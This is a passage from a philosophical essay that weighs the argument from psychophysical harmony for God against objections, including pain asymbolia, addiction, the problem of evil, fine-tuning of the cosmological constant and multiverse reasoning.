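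The revenge objection therefore does not show that theism starts out hopelessly improbable, but it does weaken the claim that harmony is very improbable without God. Under one possible law, each physical state produces whichever experience gives reasons that best fit what the state does. Cutter and Crummett mention a similar law in a footnote. The law can be stated about as briefly as the claim that God knows everything, although in purely physical terms it would be an enormous list. If a short description is enough to give theism a respectable prior probability, it should count in this law's favor too. Cutter and Crummett would answer that a naturalistic atheist can't accept a basic law about reasons, and they are probably right. But the law is then a rival to theism, and harmony supports both equally.

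### Limited creators and purposive universes

Cutter and Crummett acknowledge that their evidence may support theism-adjacent views equally well, and they do not argue that theism is better than these views. Some of them posit a creator who falls short of the traditional God. Process theists, for example, think that God is morally perfect but limited in power, and Paul Draper designed his "aesthetic deism" to fit the existence of evil better than theism does. Others need no creator. John Leslie's axiarchism says, roughly, that the universe exists because it is good that it should, and Thomas Nagel has suggested that nature itself is directed towards producing value.

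Naturalism Next objects to the label because Nagel's view, at least, is openly atheistic. Philip Goff, who described the cognitive fine-tuning problem, accepts much of the argument but does not conclude that God exists. When he debated Crummett on Premier Unbelievable, the hosts described his position as much closer to theism than to ordinary atheistic materialism.

Suppose that a purposive universe without God has the same prior odds against naturalistic atheism as theism has, 1 to 10, and that it also makes harmony 50 times as probable as naturalistic atheism does. Given harmony, the odds of theism, a purposive universe without God and naturalistic atheism are then 50 to 50 to 10. Naturalistic atheism falls to about 9 per cent, but theism reaches only about 45 per cent, compared with 83 per cent without the added rival. Harmony cannot change the odds between two views that make it equally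 probable, so those odds have to depend on other considerations, such as the simplicity of each view or how well it fits with suffering.

Some hypotheses about a limited creator predict harmony better than others. A god who could shape matter but not the psychophysical laws would be no better an explanation of why burns hurt than natural selection is. The evidence supports only creators who have power over those laws and care what creatures feel. People who reject the traditional God because of the world's suffering may find such a creator easier to believe in. Cutter and Crummett suggest that these readers take the argument as support for the whole group of views, which includes theism.

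## When experience and behaviour do not match

The argument for a designer assumes that people's experiences generally fit what their brains make them do. But doctors and psychologists have described people whose feelings, words and actions do not seem to match, and some critics think such cases weaken the argument.

Harmony is a feature of the psychophysical laws, so a case counts against it only if a brain state comes with an experience that gives the person reason to do something other than what the state makes them do. A brain can malfunction without this happening. For example, a man with dementia who thinks it is 1970 and sets off for his old office is acting sensibly on a false belief, so his case doesn't count against harmony. Experimenters also cannot observe anyone's experience directly. They compare what people say with what they do, and a mismatch between the two shows a mismatch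 between experience and behaviour only if we trust what people say about their experience.

### Pain that does not bother people

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described patients who hardly reacted to injury. When the examiner hurt one patient's hand, the patient laughed, said "oh hurts, that hurts", and held the hand out for more. These patients had pain asymbolia, the rare condition that Montesinos cited in the dispute over whether pain is always bad. Pain asymbolia follows brain damage, usually in or near the insula, a region of cortex folded deep within the side of the brain.

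In *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, Griffith and Kind (2023) describe the most careful study, which Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda published in 1988. The researchers pricked and pinched six patients, applied painful heat and pressure, and threatened to punch them. The patients barely flinched, and some laughed. Three of them also received electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, they first called the shocks painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But the gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was more than 600 per cent larger for the patients.

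Whether this is a mismatch depends on what the patients felt. The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought they felt pain without its unpleasantness. If so, the laws are harmonious even here, since a sensation that is not unpleasant gives no reason to pull away, and the patients did not pull away. Griffith and Kind doubt that they felt pain at all. One patient said it hurt but she did not know what it was, and suggested that her heart might be the trouble. Many patients also had difficulty understanding speech. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some had no such difficulty, and that people whose pain has changed may well be confused about how to describe it. They add that patients on morphine often say their pain is still there but no longer bothers them.

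There would be a real mismatch if patients with pain asymbolia found pain as unpleasant as ever. This might be so on Colin Klein's view. His *What pain asymbolia really shows* argues that these patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. If their pain is still unpleasant, they have a reason to pull away but do not act on it. The evidence does not settle whether it is, because the main reason to think it isn't unpleasant is that the patients smile and stay where they are. For the same reason, defenders of harmony cannot use asymbolia to show that feelings change in step with behaviour.

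The role of the insula is also uncertain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes Roger, who had lost almost all of his insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala to a viral infection. Many scientists had thought that these areas make pain unpleasant. In four trials with his hand in water at 0°C, Roger pulled it out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, and he gave the pain the highest possible rating in three of the trials. His words, facial expressions and withdrawal agreed despite the damage.

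### Wanting without liking

Addiction is a more promising example of disharmony, because addicts often pursue drugs they no longer enjoy much. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review an explanation they proposed in 1993. (Terry Robinson is a neuroscientist, not the philosopher who wrote about James.) They think the brain's dopamine systems make people want things but do not produce pleasure. In some people, repeated drug use makes these systems overreact to things associated with the drug, sometimes for years, so the wanting grows while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

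The idea came from experiments on rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, and Robinson and Berridge treat this as a sign of liking. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and chocolate.

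In one study, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button gave them salt water and the other gave them a dose of cocaine too small to cause pleasure, arousal or any measurable effect on the heart and blood vessels. The users said both buttons were placebos and that they had tried them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

An addict who craves a drug and seeks it is doing what the craving prompts, so any mismatch is between the behaviour and pleasure. That mismatch may come from the brain's wiring. The state that comes with pleasure normally steers the system that drives pursuit, and drugs can weaken the connection between them. Natural selection can explain the normal wiring, since an animal that wants the foods it likes will usually eat well, but it cannot explain why the liking state feels pleasant. The puzzle about pleasure therefore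 remains, but it is weaker, because a state that does not produce pursuit on its own fits pleasure less closely than the brain state behind the cook's pain fits pain.

If the cocaine users were right that they felt nothing, they had no felt reason for their choice. This is a small gap in harmony, but a missing experience is less strange than a wrong one. People adjust their balance while walking without feeling any reason to. The users were also mistaken about how often they had pressed each button, but that error was about what they did and does not show that they misdescribed their experience.

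### False alarms and false beliefs

Some severe pain has no protective function. Feinstein and colleagues describe a syndrome in which damage to the insula and nearby cortex itself causes lasting pain. It can be agonising, and one of the first recorded patients died by suicide to escape it. The laws still seem harmonious, because the patient's brain state drives a search for relief and the pain gives a reason to search. The link between that state and injury has failed, as when a faulty smoke alarm goes off in a house with no fire. The case is still evidence against a good designer, because a law that reliably matches feelings to the brain's alarms makes a false alarm as painful as a real one.

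The critics at Naturalism Next cite a 2020 experiment on colour vision as evidence that people make mistakes about experience itself. Volunteers in virtual-reality headsets looked around a scene while the researchers slowly removed the colour from the edges of their view. Many did not notice even when only a tiny area at the centre was still coloured. The critics conclude that people are badly wrong about how rich their vision is.

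The edges may still have looked colourful to the volunteers because their brains had filled in the colours. In that case, their belief about their experience was true, although they misperceived the scene. If the edges had stopped looking colourful, the belief was false, and semantic harmony is incomplete. Other psychophysical laws could have made the belief true by giving the volunteers colourful experiences, but this would have improved semantic harmony by making their perception of the grey scene less accurate.

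The critics also list false memories, memory lapses and brain diseases. In one study, people were more likely to pick Alexander Hamilton as a former president than some men who had held the office. These are faults in how brains store and use information. A designer might have prevented them, but like bad backs, they are evidence about the design of bodies, not about the laws that link brains with experiences.

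### A second likelihood ratio

Few of these cases clearly show a fault in the laws, but Montesinos and Benjamin's objection relies on suffering as well as on these cases. They call it the objection from understated evidence, following the philosopher Paul Draper. Draper objects to citing a general fact that favours a hypothesis while leaving out more specific facts that count against it. For example, a prosecutor might tell the jury that the defendant was in the same city as the victim, but not mention that he was in hospital there. In their objection, the general fact is harmony, and the specific facts are the mismatches and the amount of suffering.

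Let T be theism, N naturalistic atheism, H the fact that experience and behaviour broadly match, and D the details. Then:

P(H & D|T) / P(H & D|N) = ( P(H|T) / P(H|N) ) × ( P(D|H & T) / P(D|H & N) )

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio from the argument for a designer. The second compares how probable the details are on each hypothesis, given that there is harmony. Suppose the first factor is 50, and a harmonious world has a 50 per cent chance of containing this much suffering and mismatch if there is no God, and a 1 per cent chance if there is. The second factor is then 1/50, which exactly cancels the first, so someone who started with odds of 1 to 10 on theism would keep those odds. If the details had a 10 per cent chance given God, the product would be 10 and she would end up at even odds.

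Atheists often say that suffering is to be expected if there is no God, because pain evolved as an alarm. This assumes that the brain state serving as the alarm comes with pain. If every brain state came with the same buzzing noise, nobody would feel pain. The probability of suffering therefore has to be calculated on the assumption that there is harmony, and an atheist who calls suffering unsurprising on that assumption has already accepted harmony, which is the improbable part. Cutter and Crummett suggest that suffering may belong to the background knowledge that sets the prior odds of God's existence. Anyone who has already lowered those odds because of suffering should not count it again.

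### Laws that are good enough

Crummett replied, in an interview the critics cite, that theism predicts only that the laws will be good enough, and that ours are. The critics answer with an example of two robots, one that makes objects of random shapes and one that makes perfect spheres and has everything it needs to do so. If a fairly round object with lumps and dents appears, they say, we have no good evidence that the sphere-making robot made it. They want theists to state a principle about what God would do and show that it does not make our particular mixture of harmony and disharmony very improbable.

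The robot analogy supports the critics only if the sphere-making robot almost never makes mistakes. Suppose the random robot makes an object like this one once in a million tries, and the sphere-maker does so once in a thousand. The object is then a thousand times as probable if the sphere-maker made it. The critics suggest a principle that would rule out such mistakes in God's case, namely that God never wills anything that entails horrific suffering for his creatures. Someone certain of this principle should reject theism however strong the evidence from harmony, but someone 90 per cent sure of it still has to consider the 10 per cent chance that it is false.

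The critics add that, even if God wanted only good-enough laws, there might be so many that ours would be astronomically improbable whether or not he exists. But the likelihood ratio can still be large. Suppose one conceivable law in 10,000 is good enough, all laws are equally probable without God, and God would choose evenly among the good-enough ones. Each of those laws is then 10,000 times as probable with God as without. The critics are right that God would presumably prefer better laws. If ours are in the worse half of the good-enough laws, and there is only a 2 per cent chance that God would choose from that half, the ratio falls to 400.

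### A small chance of an explanation

In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett reply to the problem of suffering without defending any particular theodicy, or account of why God would allow suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many theodicies, including ones that appeal to character, free will and the afterlife. Cutter and Crummett argue that harmony is so much more probable if God exists that even a very small chance that some theodicy works might be enough for the evidence from harmony to outweigh the evidence from evil.

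Suppose the details are equally probable with or without God if some theodicy works, and impossible with God if none does. The second factor then equals the probability that some theodicy works. The table multiplies this probability by three illustrative ratios for harmony. Results above 1 favour God, and results below 1 favour naturalistic atheism.

| Chance that some theodicy works | Harmony ratio 50 | Harmony ratio 10,000 | Harmony ratio 1,000,000 |
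|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 10 | 1,000 |

So the reply is strong if harmony's ratio is in the thousands, but not if it is 50. The philosopher from the last section, who gives a 2 per cent chance to a theory that guarantees harmony, cannot use a ratio above 50. For her, harmony and suffering together favour God only if the chance that some theodicy works is above 2 per cent. The theodicy must also make even the death of a child from cancer much less surprising, not only explain why God might allow some hardship.

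Adelstein argued that any theodicy that explains evil would also explain the mismatches. In their follow-up, Montesinos and Benjamin reply that a false belief about colour at the edge of one's vision builds no virtue and gives nobody more freedom. They are right, but such a belief does very little harm, so a good God would have little reason to prevent it. Addiction and false memory are better examples for them. Both make it harder to choose well, so a God who allowed suffering for the sake of free choice or good character would have had a reason to prevent them.

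Montesinos and Benjamin also think that the mixture of harmony and disharmony fits best with a universe that tends towards the good but has no perfect God. In the last section's illustration, harmony left the odds of theism, a purposive universe and naturalistic atheism at 50 to 50 to 10. Suppose that the details are as probable in a purposive universe as on atheism, but only one fiftieth as probable on theism. The odds are then 1 to 50 to 10, which gives the purposive universe a probability of about 82 per cent and theism less than 2 per cent. But the critics complained that theists do not say exactly what we should expect from God, and a tendency towards the good is at least as vague. Until somebody says how strong the tendency is, we have little reason to think it predicts this much suffering.

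### Harmony and the problem of evil

Harmony may also make the problem of evil worse, since nobody in the lukewarm world would be in agony. But laws that swapped pleasure and pain would be worse than ours. Under our laws, creatures try to avoid what hurts and often succeed, so harmony prevents some suffering as well as making it possible.

Given dualism and causal closure, we don't need pain to warn us of danger, which is a reason theists often give for why God allows it. Montesinos and Benjamin argue that if pain could conceivably have gone with other behaviour, people could also have avoided injury without feeling anything so terrible. No biological purpose, they say, requires burning to death to be as agonising as it is. Interactionists can say that pain helps cause us to pull away from danger, but a God who chose the laws could have given a milder feeling the same power.

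A defender could reply that these milder laws would be disharmonious. A woman who screamed and fought to escape a fire while feeling only slight warmth would be reacting far more strongly than her experience justified. This mismatch is a drawback, but almost anyone in the fire would gladly accept it. So a good God who valued harmony would have a reason to match feelings to behaviour for scraped knees and burnt fingers but to limit how bad the worst pains could get.

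A law with such a limit might be more complicated than ours, and perhaps God prefers simple laws. But Cutter and Crummett cannot easily give this reply, because their argument assumes that God would pass over simpler laws, such as the buzzing law, for the sake of harmony. If harmony is worth some extra complexity, sparing people the worst agony seems worth some too.

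## The comparison with the constants of physics

The argument from harmony has the same form as the older fine-tuning argument. Since the 1970s, physicists have noticed that modest changes to certain physical constants would have left the universe without life, and some philosophers take this as evidence that someone chose the constants' values. Critics have found weaknesses in the fine-tuning argument over the decades, and some of these matter more for harmony than for physics.

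### The energy of empty space

The cosmological constant is a good example because its effect on life is easy to follow. It represents the energy of empty space, and a positive constant makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Barnes's *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021) gives its measured value as about 1.2 × 10⁻¹²³ in Planck units, in which the speed of light, the strength of gravity and the basic constant of quantum theory all equal one. Quantum theory suggests a far larger number. The fields associated with particles such as the electron all contribute to the energy of empty space. Even at energies that experiments have thoroughly explored, such a contribution is about 10⁻⁶⁸, some 55 orders of magnitude too large. The positive and negative contributions must cancel almost perfectly, and no known principle makes them do so.

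Galaxies form when gravity pulls slightly denser patches of matter together before the expansion of the universe can disperse them. Matter thins out as the universe grows, but the energy of empty space does not, so it eventually dominates. The expansion then accelerates, and patches that have not yet collapsed never will. The larger the cosmological constant, the sooner this happens. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated that the largest constant that would still allow galaxies to form was about 550 times the present density of matter, or 3 × 10⁻¹²¹. This is roughly 250 times the value astronomers have since measured. With a constant that large, the energy of empty space would have begun to dominate when matter was 250 times as dense as it was when this actually happened, and distances in the universe were about a sixth as great. A negative constant makes the universe collapse.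 At −10⁻⁶⁸, it would do so in less than a billionth of a second.

To get a probability from such a limit, Barnes divides the width of the life-permitting range by the width of the range the theory allows, assuming all values in that range are equally plausible. If we consider only positive values up to 10⁻⁶⁸, the probability of life is 3 × 10⁻¹²¹ divided by 10⁻⁶⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁵³. If the range extends to the Planck scale, where existing theories stop being reliable, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹²¹.

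The limit is not sharp. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, modelled universes with cosmological constants from zero to 100,000 times the measured value. The share of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars peaked at about 27 per cent, for constants between a hundredth of the measured value and the measured value. It fell below 5 per cent only when the constant was more than 100 times the measured value. But even if life could survive at up to 100,000 times the measured value, the probability on the narrower range would still be only about 1 in 10⁵⁰.

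Other constants raise similar questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine Tuning* entry, if the weak nuclear force had been about ten times weaker, helium would soon have formed in the early universe, so long-lived stars such as the sun, which burn hydrogen, would not exist.

### Two arguments with one form

The argument for a designer runs as follows. Nearly all the values the constant might have had would have left the universe without stars or life. Life is valuable, so a good God would have a reason to choose a value that permits it, while chance would not favour such a value. So:

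P(life | theism) ≫ P(life | naturalistic atheism)

If we replace "life" with "harmony", we have Cutter and Crummett's argument. The two differ in what fills the form.

| | Cosmological constant | Psychophysical laws |
|---|---|---|
| What could have been different | One number in known equations | The whole function from physical states to experiences |
| The fortunate outcome | Galaxies and stars, and therefore life | Experiences that fit behaviour, beliefs and reports |
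| How we know the alternatives | By calculating from the equations | By imagining them |
| What the designer values | The existence of living, conscious creatures | Lives that make sense to those who live them |

The last row shows that the argument from the constants partly depends on harmony. A universe with the right constants and the buzzing law would contain stars, planets and bodies that behaved exactly like ours, but nobody in it would enjoy, see or understand anything. A good God would have little reason to make such a universe. So when defenders of the argument from the constants say that life is valuable, they are assuming psychophysical laws that make it worth living. The argument from harmony uses those laws as evidence instead of assuming them, though it does assume that there are creatures with complicated brains for the laws to apply to.

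### Alternatives that nobody can calculate

The most important difference is how we know the alternatives. In physicists' equations, the cosmological constant is a number that the theory doesn't fix. They can change that number, keep everything else the same, and work out what would happen. Sorini and colleagues did this for universes that nobody will ever observe.

Nobody can do this for the laws linking brains and experiences, because nobody has written them down. Pautz's formula assigns the experience f(P) to a subject in physical state P but doesn't specify f. It contains no number to vary, and we don't know whether the true laws contain one. Philosophers discussing alternative laws usually describe the result, such as a world where burns feel pleasant, without stating the law that would produce it.

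Donahue borrows from Michael Rota the example of a dealer who deals himself three royal flushes in a row. The other players rightly suspect him, partly because they know he would want those hands and partly because they know what is in the deck, so they can work out how rarely such hands turn up by chance. With harmony, we know the actual pairing of experiences with brain states, but not which other pairings were possible. Perhaps the laws could have paired them in any way at all, or perhaps some deep principle allows only a few pairings.

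This ignorance has one advantage for Cutter and Crummett. We can know that a world where burns feel pleasant is disharmonious just by understanding the description, whereas we have to trust a complicated model of galaxies to know whether a universe with 200 times our cosmological constant would contain life.

The contrast between physics and harmony may also be temporary. Barnes imagines a final theory of physics that contains no adjustable numbers. One could still ask why those equations, rather than others, describe the world, but physicists could no longer vary a constant and calculate the result. They could only compare the actual laws with other conceivable laws, as philosophers already do with harmony. Some defenders of the argument from physics already rely on conceivable laws too, because they cite the form of the physical laws as well as the constants. Anyone who thinks that merely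 conceivable alternatives are worthless therefore has to give up that part of the argument, though not the part that relies on the cosmological constant.

### No even spread over an infinite range

Assigning probabilities becomes harder when there is no limit on the possible values. Pruss (2003) illustrates this in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning* with a hypothetical constant K that permits life only between 8.0 and 20.2. If K could be any positive number up to a million, and all values were equally plausible, the probability of life would be 12.2 divided by a million, or about 1 in 82,000. But if K has no upper limit and every value is equally plausible, the stretch from 0 to 1 must have the same probability as the stretch from 1 to 2, and so on forever. The total is then zero if that probability is zero and infinite if it is greater than zero, whereas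 probabilities have to add up to one.

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, concluded that a narrow life-permitting range gives us no probability at all. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, pressed a similar objection, pointing out that on the usual way of measuring ranges, any finite interval has probability zero compared with the whole number line. If life needed a constant K to lie anywhere between one ten-billionth and ten billion, nobody would find that remarkable, but on this measure such "coarse tuning" would be as good evidence for a designer as the narrow range.

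Colyvan and colleagues also reject the reply that defenders need only a rough comparison of probabilities. Any such comparison relies on Bayes' theorem, they argue, and the theorem cannot be used when the evidence has probability zero. But with T for theism, N for naturalistic atheism and E for life, the probability of the evidence is:

P(E) = P(E|T) × P(T) + P(E|N) × P(N)

Even if life has probability zero under N, the first product is above zero as long as God might exist and might choose life. The theorem then gives a defined result, which is that theism is certain. This is a worse problem for defenders than an undefined probability, because coarse tuning would make theism certain too. So they need a way to avoid giving life probability zero under N.

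Physics offers a limit to the range of the cosmological constant. Field theories become unreliable at the Planck scale, so a physicist can stop there without choosing the cut-off to suit the argument. Colyvan and colleagues allow that limits set by physics might rescue the argument, but they doubt that the choice of range is neutral. They ask, for instance, why a designer who could change the laws should have to respect a range that depends on them. They also object that nobody knows that probability is spread evenly within the range, and that life could equally well be evidence that it is concentrated on the life-permitting values. The choice of range matters less than it seems to, because only an extreme choice would make a difference. To give life a probability of even 1 per cent, the range would have to end at 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁹, but the known fields contribute energies about 10⁵¹ times larger.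 The proposal that probability is concentrated on the life-permitting values resembles the hypothesis that someone rigged a coin to produce one particular jumbled sequence, since nobody had a reason to expect that concentration before looking.

The objection is harder to answer for psychophysical harmony than for the constants. Physics supplies no cut-off for the range of possible psychophysical laws, because there is no equation to take one from. There may be infinitely many possible experiences, including colours nobody has seen and pains of every intensity, and so infinitely many possible laws. A range of values for a constant can be called narrow because numbers have distances between them, but nobody knows what it would mean for one psychophysical law to be twice as far from ours as another.

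If there are infinitely many harmonious and disharmonious laws, Cutter and Crummett also can't show by counting them that the "overwhelming majority" are disharmonious. Each harmonious law has a disharmonious counterpart that swaps pleasure and pain, and swapping them back recovers the original.

### Rough comparisons

Pruss answers that sensible people make comparisons that standard probability theory can't represent. Suppose a bomb is going to explode somewhere in an infinite universe, and no place is more likely than any other. Standard theory can't spread the probability evenly over infinitely many places. Yet nobody on Earth has reason to worry, because the explosion is more than 10⁴⁴ times as likely to happen somewhere in the Andromeda galaxy as within a thousand miles of us. If it did happen in a large city, we should suspect that a malevolent person had chosen the place. Pruss thinks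 the argument from coarse tuning is good for the same reason.

Harmony allows a comparison of this kind. Exchanging pleasure, pain and neutral feeling in every possible way throughout any psychophysical law produces a family of at most six laws. At most one of them can make creatures generally pursue what is pleasant, avoid what is painful and ignore what is neither. Every conceivable law belongs to exactly one such family. So someone who considers the members of each family equally probable should give hedonic harmony a probability of at most one in six, however she divides her confidence among the infinitely many families.

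Using a family of six possible pairings avoids the infinite range, but if God had an even chance of choosing harmony, it would guarantee a likelihood ratio of only three. Larger families, such as the 120 ways of ranking five injuries by painfulness, would give larger ratios, but a simple law could favour the right ranking, so their members are not equally probable. Even the family of six assumes that reasoning alone does not favour the actual pairing. A philosopher who thinks that pain is by definition a state that creatures avoid will reject that assumption.

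Comparisons between equally simple laws therefore support a modest ratio for pleasure and pain. To reach 50, let alone 10,000, Cutter and Crummett need to rely more on simplicity. They could rank the laws from simplest to most complicated and assign them decreasing probabilities that sum to one, as in the reply to the revenge objection. The infinite range then causes no trouble, but the ratio depends on how high the harmonious laws rank. Physicists can compare the simplicity of their equations because they have the equations, whereas the ranking of psychophysical laws depends on which terms we use to state them, and nobody knows which terms are right.

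Simplicity favours the argument from harmony over the argument from the cosmological constant in one respect. Before 1998, when astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, physicists hoped that some principle would set the constant to exactly zero. Stars would form in such a universe, so the simplest value would have explained why the constant permits life, and the design argument from this constant would have lost most of its force. By contrast, the simplest psychophysical laws that anyone has suggested, such as the buzzing law, are disharmonious.

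### The net and the firing squad

Another objection to the older argument accepts that life-permitting constants are improbable but denies that finding them is evidence of anything. Nobody could have observed a universe without observers. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, has defended this objection with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a netful of fish, all of them more than ten inches long. This looks like evidence that every fish in the lake is that long, until we learn that the net's holes let smaller fish escape. The catch would have looked the same whatever else was in the lake. Sober argues that the probabilities in the design argument should likewise take into account that we exist:

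P(life-permitting constants | theism & we exist) = P(life-permitting constants | naturalistic atheism & we exist) = 1

The likelihood ratio is then one, so the constants support neither side.

John Leslie replies with the story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed them hitting him, but he would be wrong to conclude that his survival is no evidence about whether they meant to miss. Sober at first accepted that the prisoner, unlike a bystander, learns nothing from his survival, a view few people find believable. He later looked instead for a difference between the prisoner's case and that of the constants. The prisoner was alive before the shots and could ask what would happen to him, whereas nobody was alive before the constants had their values.

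This difference probably doesn't matter. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, describes a woman named Jane who learns that a fertility doctor rolled two dice and would fertilise the egg she came from only on a double six. Goff uses the story for another purpose, but a modified version tests Sober's second answer. Suppose Jane knows only that the doctor either rolled the dice or followed the usual practice of fertilising every egg, and that these were equally likely beforehand. She didn't exist before her conception and could not have observed its failure. But if 1,800 eggs went through each procedure, the usual practice would produce 1,800 embryos and the dice about 50. Jane should therefore think the usual practice about 36 times as likely as the dice. A defender of Sober can answer that she is relying on frequencies among many people, and that we have no such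 frequencies for universes. But this is a reason to be cautious about every probability in the design argument, not a special reason to ignore our own existence.

The objection has less force against harmony to begin with, because people whose pleasures and pains were swapped would still be observers.

### Many universes and the gambler

Some physicists agree that an explanation is needed but think that many universes can provide it. In some theories of the early universe, rapid expansion never stops everywhere at once, and new regions, which Barnes calls sub-universes, keep forming with different constants. If there are enough of them, some will permit life, and any observers will find themselves in one of those.

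Ian Hacking objected in 1987 that this kind of inference commits the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler arrives, sees somebody roll a double six, and concludes that the dice have probably been rolled many times that evening. But earlier rolls don't make a double six more likely on the roll he saw. Roger White developed the objection in 2000. Suppose a universe's constants have n equally probable settings, only one of which permits life. The probability that some universe permits life rises with the number of universes, but the probability that ours does is 1/n, however many others there are. Our evidence is that our universe permits life, and White argues that we may not replace it with the weaker fact that some universe does.

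The obvious answer is that we could only have observed a universe that permits life. Goff, who defends the charge, uses several stories about Jane to argue that this is not enough. In one, Jane is asleep while an unknown number of people each roll a pair of dice, and somebody will wake her if any of them rolls a double six. When she wakes, she can reasonably suspect that there were many players. In another, each sleeper has her own partner, and Jane wakes only if her partner rolls a double six, so the number of other partners is irrelevant. White thinks our situation is like the second case. It would be like the first only if we had been something like disembodied spirits, searching for whichever universe permitted life.

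Defenders of many universes have criticized this comparison in different ways. Some say that our universe could not have existed with other constants, so it was never at risk of being lifeless. Goff answers that our universe could have had different constants on the best-known scientific version of the many-universe theory, which combines eternal inflation with string theory. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, argues that the crucial question is how a universe comes to be observed, and that the evidence still supports many universes once we take this into account.

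The most systematic reply is by Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*. They imagine universes with labels stamped on the outside, where the inhabitants can't read them. Roger lives in Universe One and names his universe "alpha". The chance that Universe One permits life is 1/n whatever else exists. White's argument needs the further step that Roger should give "alpha permits life" a probability of 1/n, but this doesn't follow, because Roger doesn't know that alpha is Universe One.

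Isaacs and colleagues then examine three leading theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. All three imply, at least under some simplifying assumptions, that fine-tuned life in our own universe is evidence for many universes. They also prove that any rule meeting a few reasonable conditions has the same result. On one of the theories, however, merely being alive would support many universes just as much, so fine-tuning adds nothing to the evidence. Someone who finds that hard to believe may prefer White's verdict, and Goff's article shows that the charge still has defenders.

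Examples alone seem unlikely to settle the matter. Friederich (2018) examined two other problems in which inferring many cases from one fortunate case looks reasonable. In both, he found independent evidence that the many cases existed, so neither problem can show that the inference would be sound without such evidence. The two sides disagree about whether we should reason as though we had been tied to this universe from the start, as Jane is to her partner, or as though we might have turned up in any universe with life. Saad faces a version of the same charge, because he argues that harmony is less in need of explanation if there are many more minds than we know of, most of them without harmony.

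Even if the inference is legitimate, positing many universes does not solve the problem of infinite ranges. Suppose there are infinitely many universes with life and infinitely many without. We could list them so that one in every thousand has life, or so that every second one does, and both lists would include every universe exactly once. So the proportion with life is undefined until someone chooses a way to measure it. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and Barnes describes it as unsolved.

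Physicists can still test particular choices. Sorini and colleagues assumed that all small values of the cosmological constant are equally common and that observers are as common as stars. Half of all observers would then see a constant more than 539 times as large as ours, and only 0.5 per cent would see one as small as ours or smaller. They conclude that either this kind of reasoning is invalid or other constants vary as well. A probability of 0.5 per cent is low for a theory that should make our observations typical, but it is still vastly higher than 1 in 10⁵⁰, so it does not support the view that there is a single universe whose constants arose by chance.

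## Many universes and what an observer must find

If there are many universes with different constants, observers should expect to find constants that permit life. A similar explanation of harmony works only if the psychophysical laws also vary from one universe to another. If they do, perhaps because some mechanism gives each universe its laws at random, then with enough universes, burns will hurt and round things will look round in at least some of them. Philosophers who think that such explanations commit the inverse gambler's fallacy will reject this one too. Cutter and Crummett take no side on that question, but argue that the explanation fails for harmony even if it succeeds for the constants.

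### How little harmony an observer needs

In a large enough multiverse, a rotting corpse will occasionally come back to life by chance. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett point out that someone who saw this would still have evidence for God, because almost no observers in a godless multiverse ever see it. The physical constants are different, because a universe with the wrong constants contains nobody to observe them.

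Cutter and Crummett think that, although observers must find constants that permit life, they need not find as much harmony as we do. They allow that a subject with only chaotic experiences might not count as an observer, so observers may need a little harmony. But their pleasures and pains could be swapped, eating when hungry could feel like nothing in particular, or their hearing could be disharmonious while their other senses were normal. If most observers have some mismatch of this kind, it is surprising that we don't.

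Suppose that a million universes contain equal numbers of observers, and that 1,000 of these universes are fully harmonious. If we reason as typical observers, our chance of finding full harmony is 1 in 1,000. A single universe with observers and randomly chosen laws would have the same chance of being fully harmonious, so positing many universes does not explain the harmony.

If only fully harmonious universes contain beings who can ask why there is harmony, anyone who asks is certain to live in one. In that case, the other universes do help explain the harmony, because a single universe would probably have contained nobody to ask.

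Another, intermediate possibility is that beings who ask the question need perceptions that fit their surroundings, but not feelings that fit their behaviour. Pleasure, pain and neutral feeling can be matched to behaviour in six ways, one of which is ours. If each of the 1,000 harmonious universes has five counterparts that differ only in this respect, 6,000 universes contain beings who ask the question.

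| Whom we count | Universes that contain them | Fully harmonious universes | Chance of finding full harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observers | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Beings who can ask, if asking requires fitting perceptions only | 6,000 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Beings who can ask, if asking requires full harmony | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

### Boltzmann brains

Cutter and Crummett compare their argument with a problem in cosmology. In a universe that lasts long enough, random movements of particles will occasionally assemble a working brain, complete with false memories, which soon falls apart. Physicists call these accidents Boltzmann brains. Small accidents are far more common than large ones, so on some theories nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains. Someone who accepts such a theory should expect to find only enough order to make up a brain, and should be astonished to find a whole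 planet. Cutter and Crummett say the same about finding far more harmony than an observer needs.

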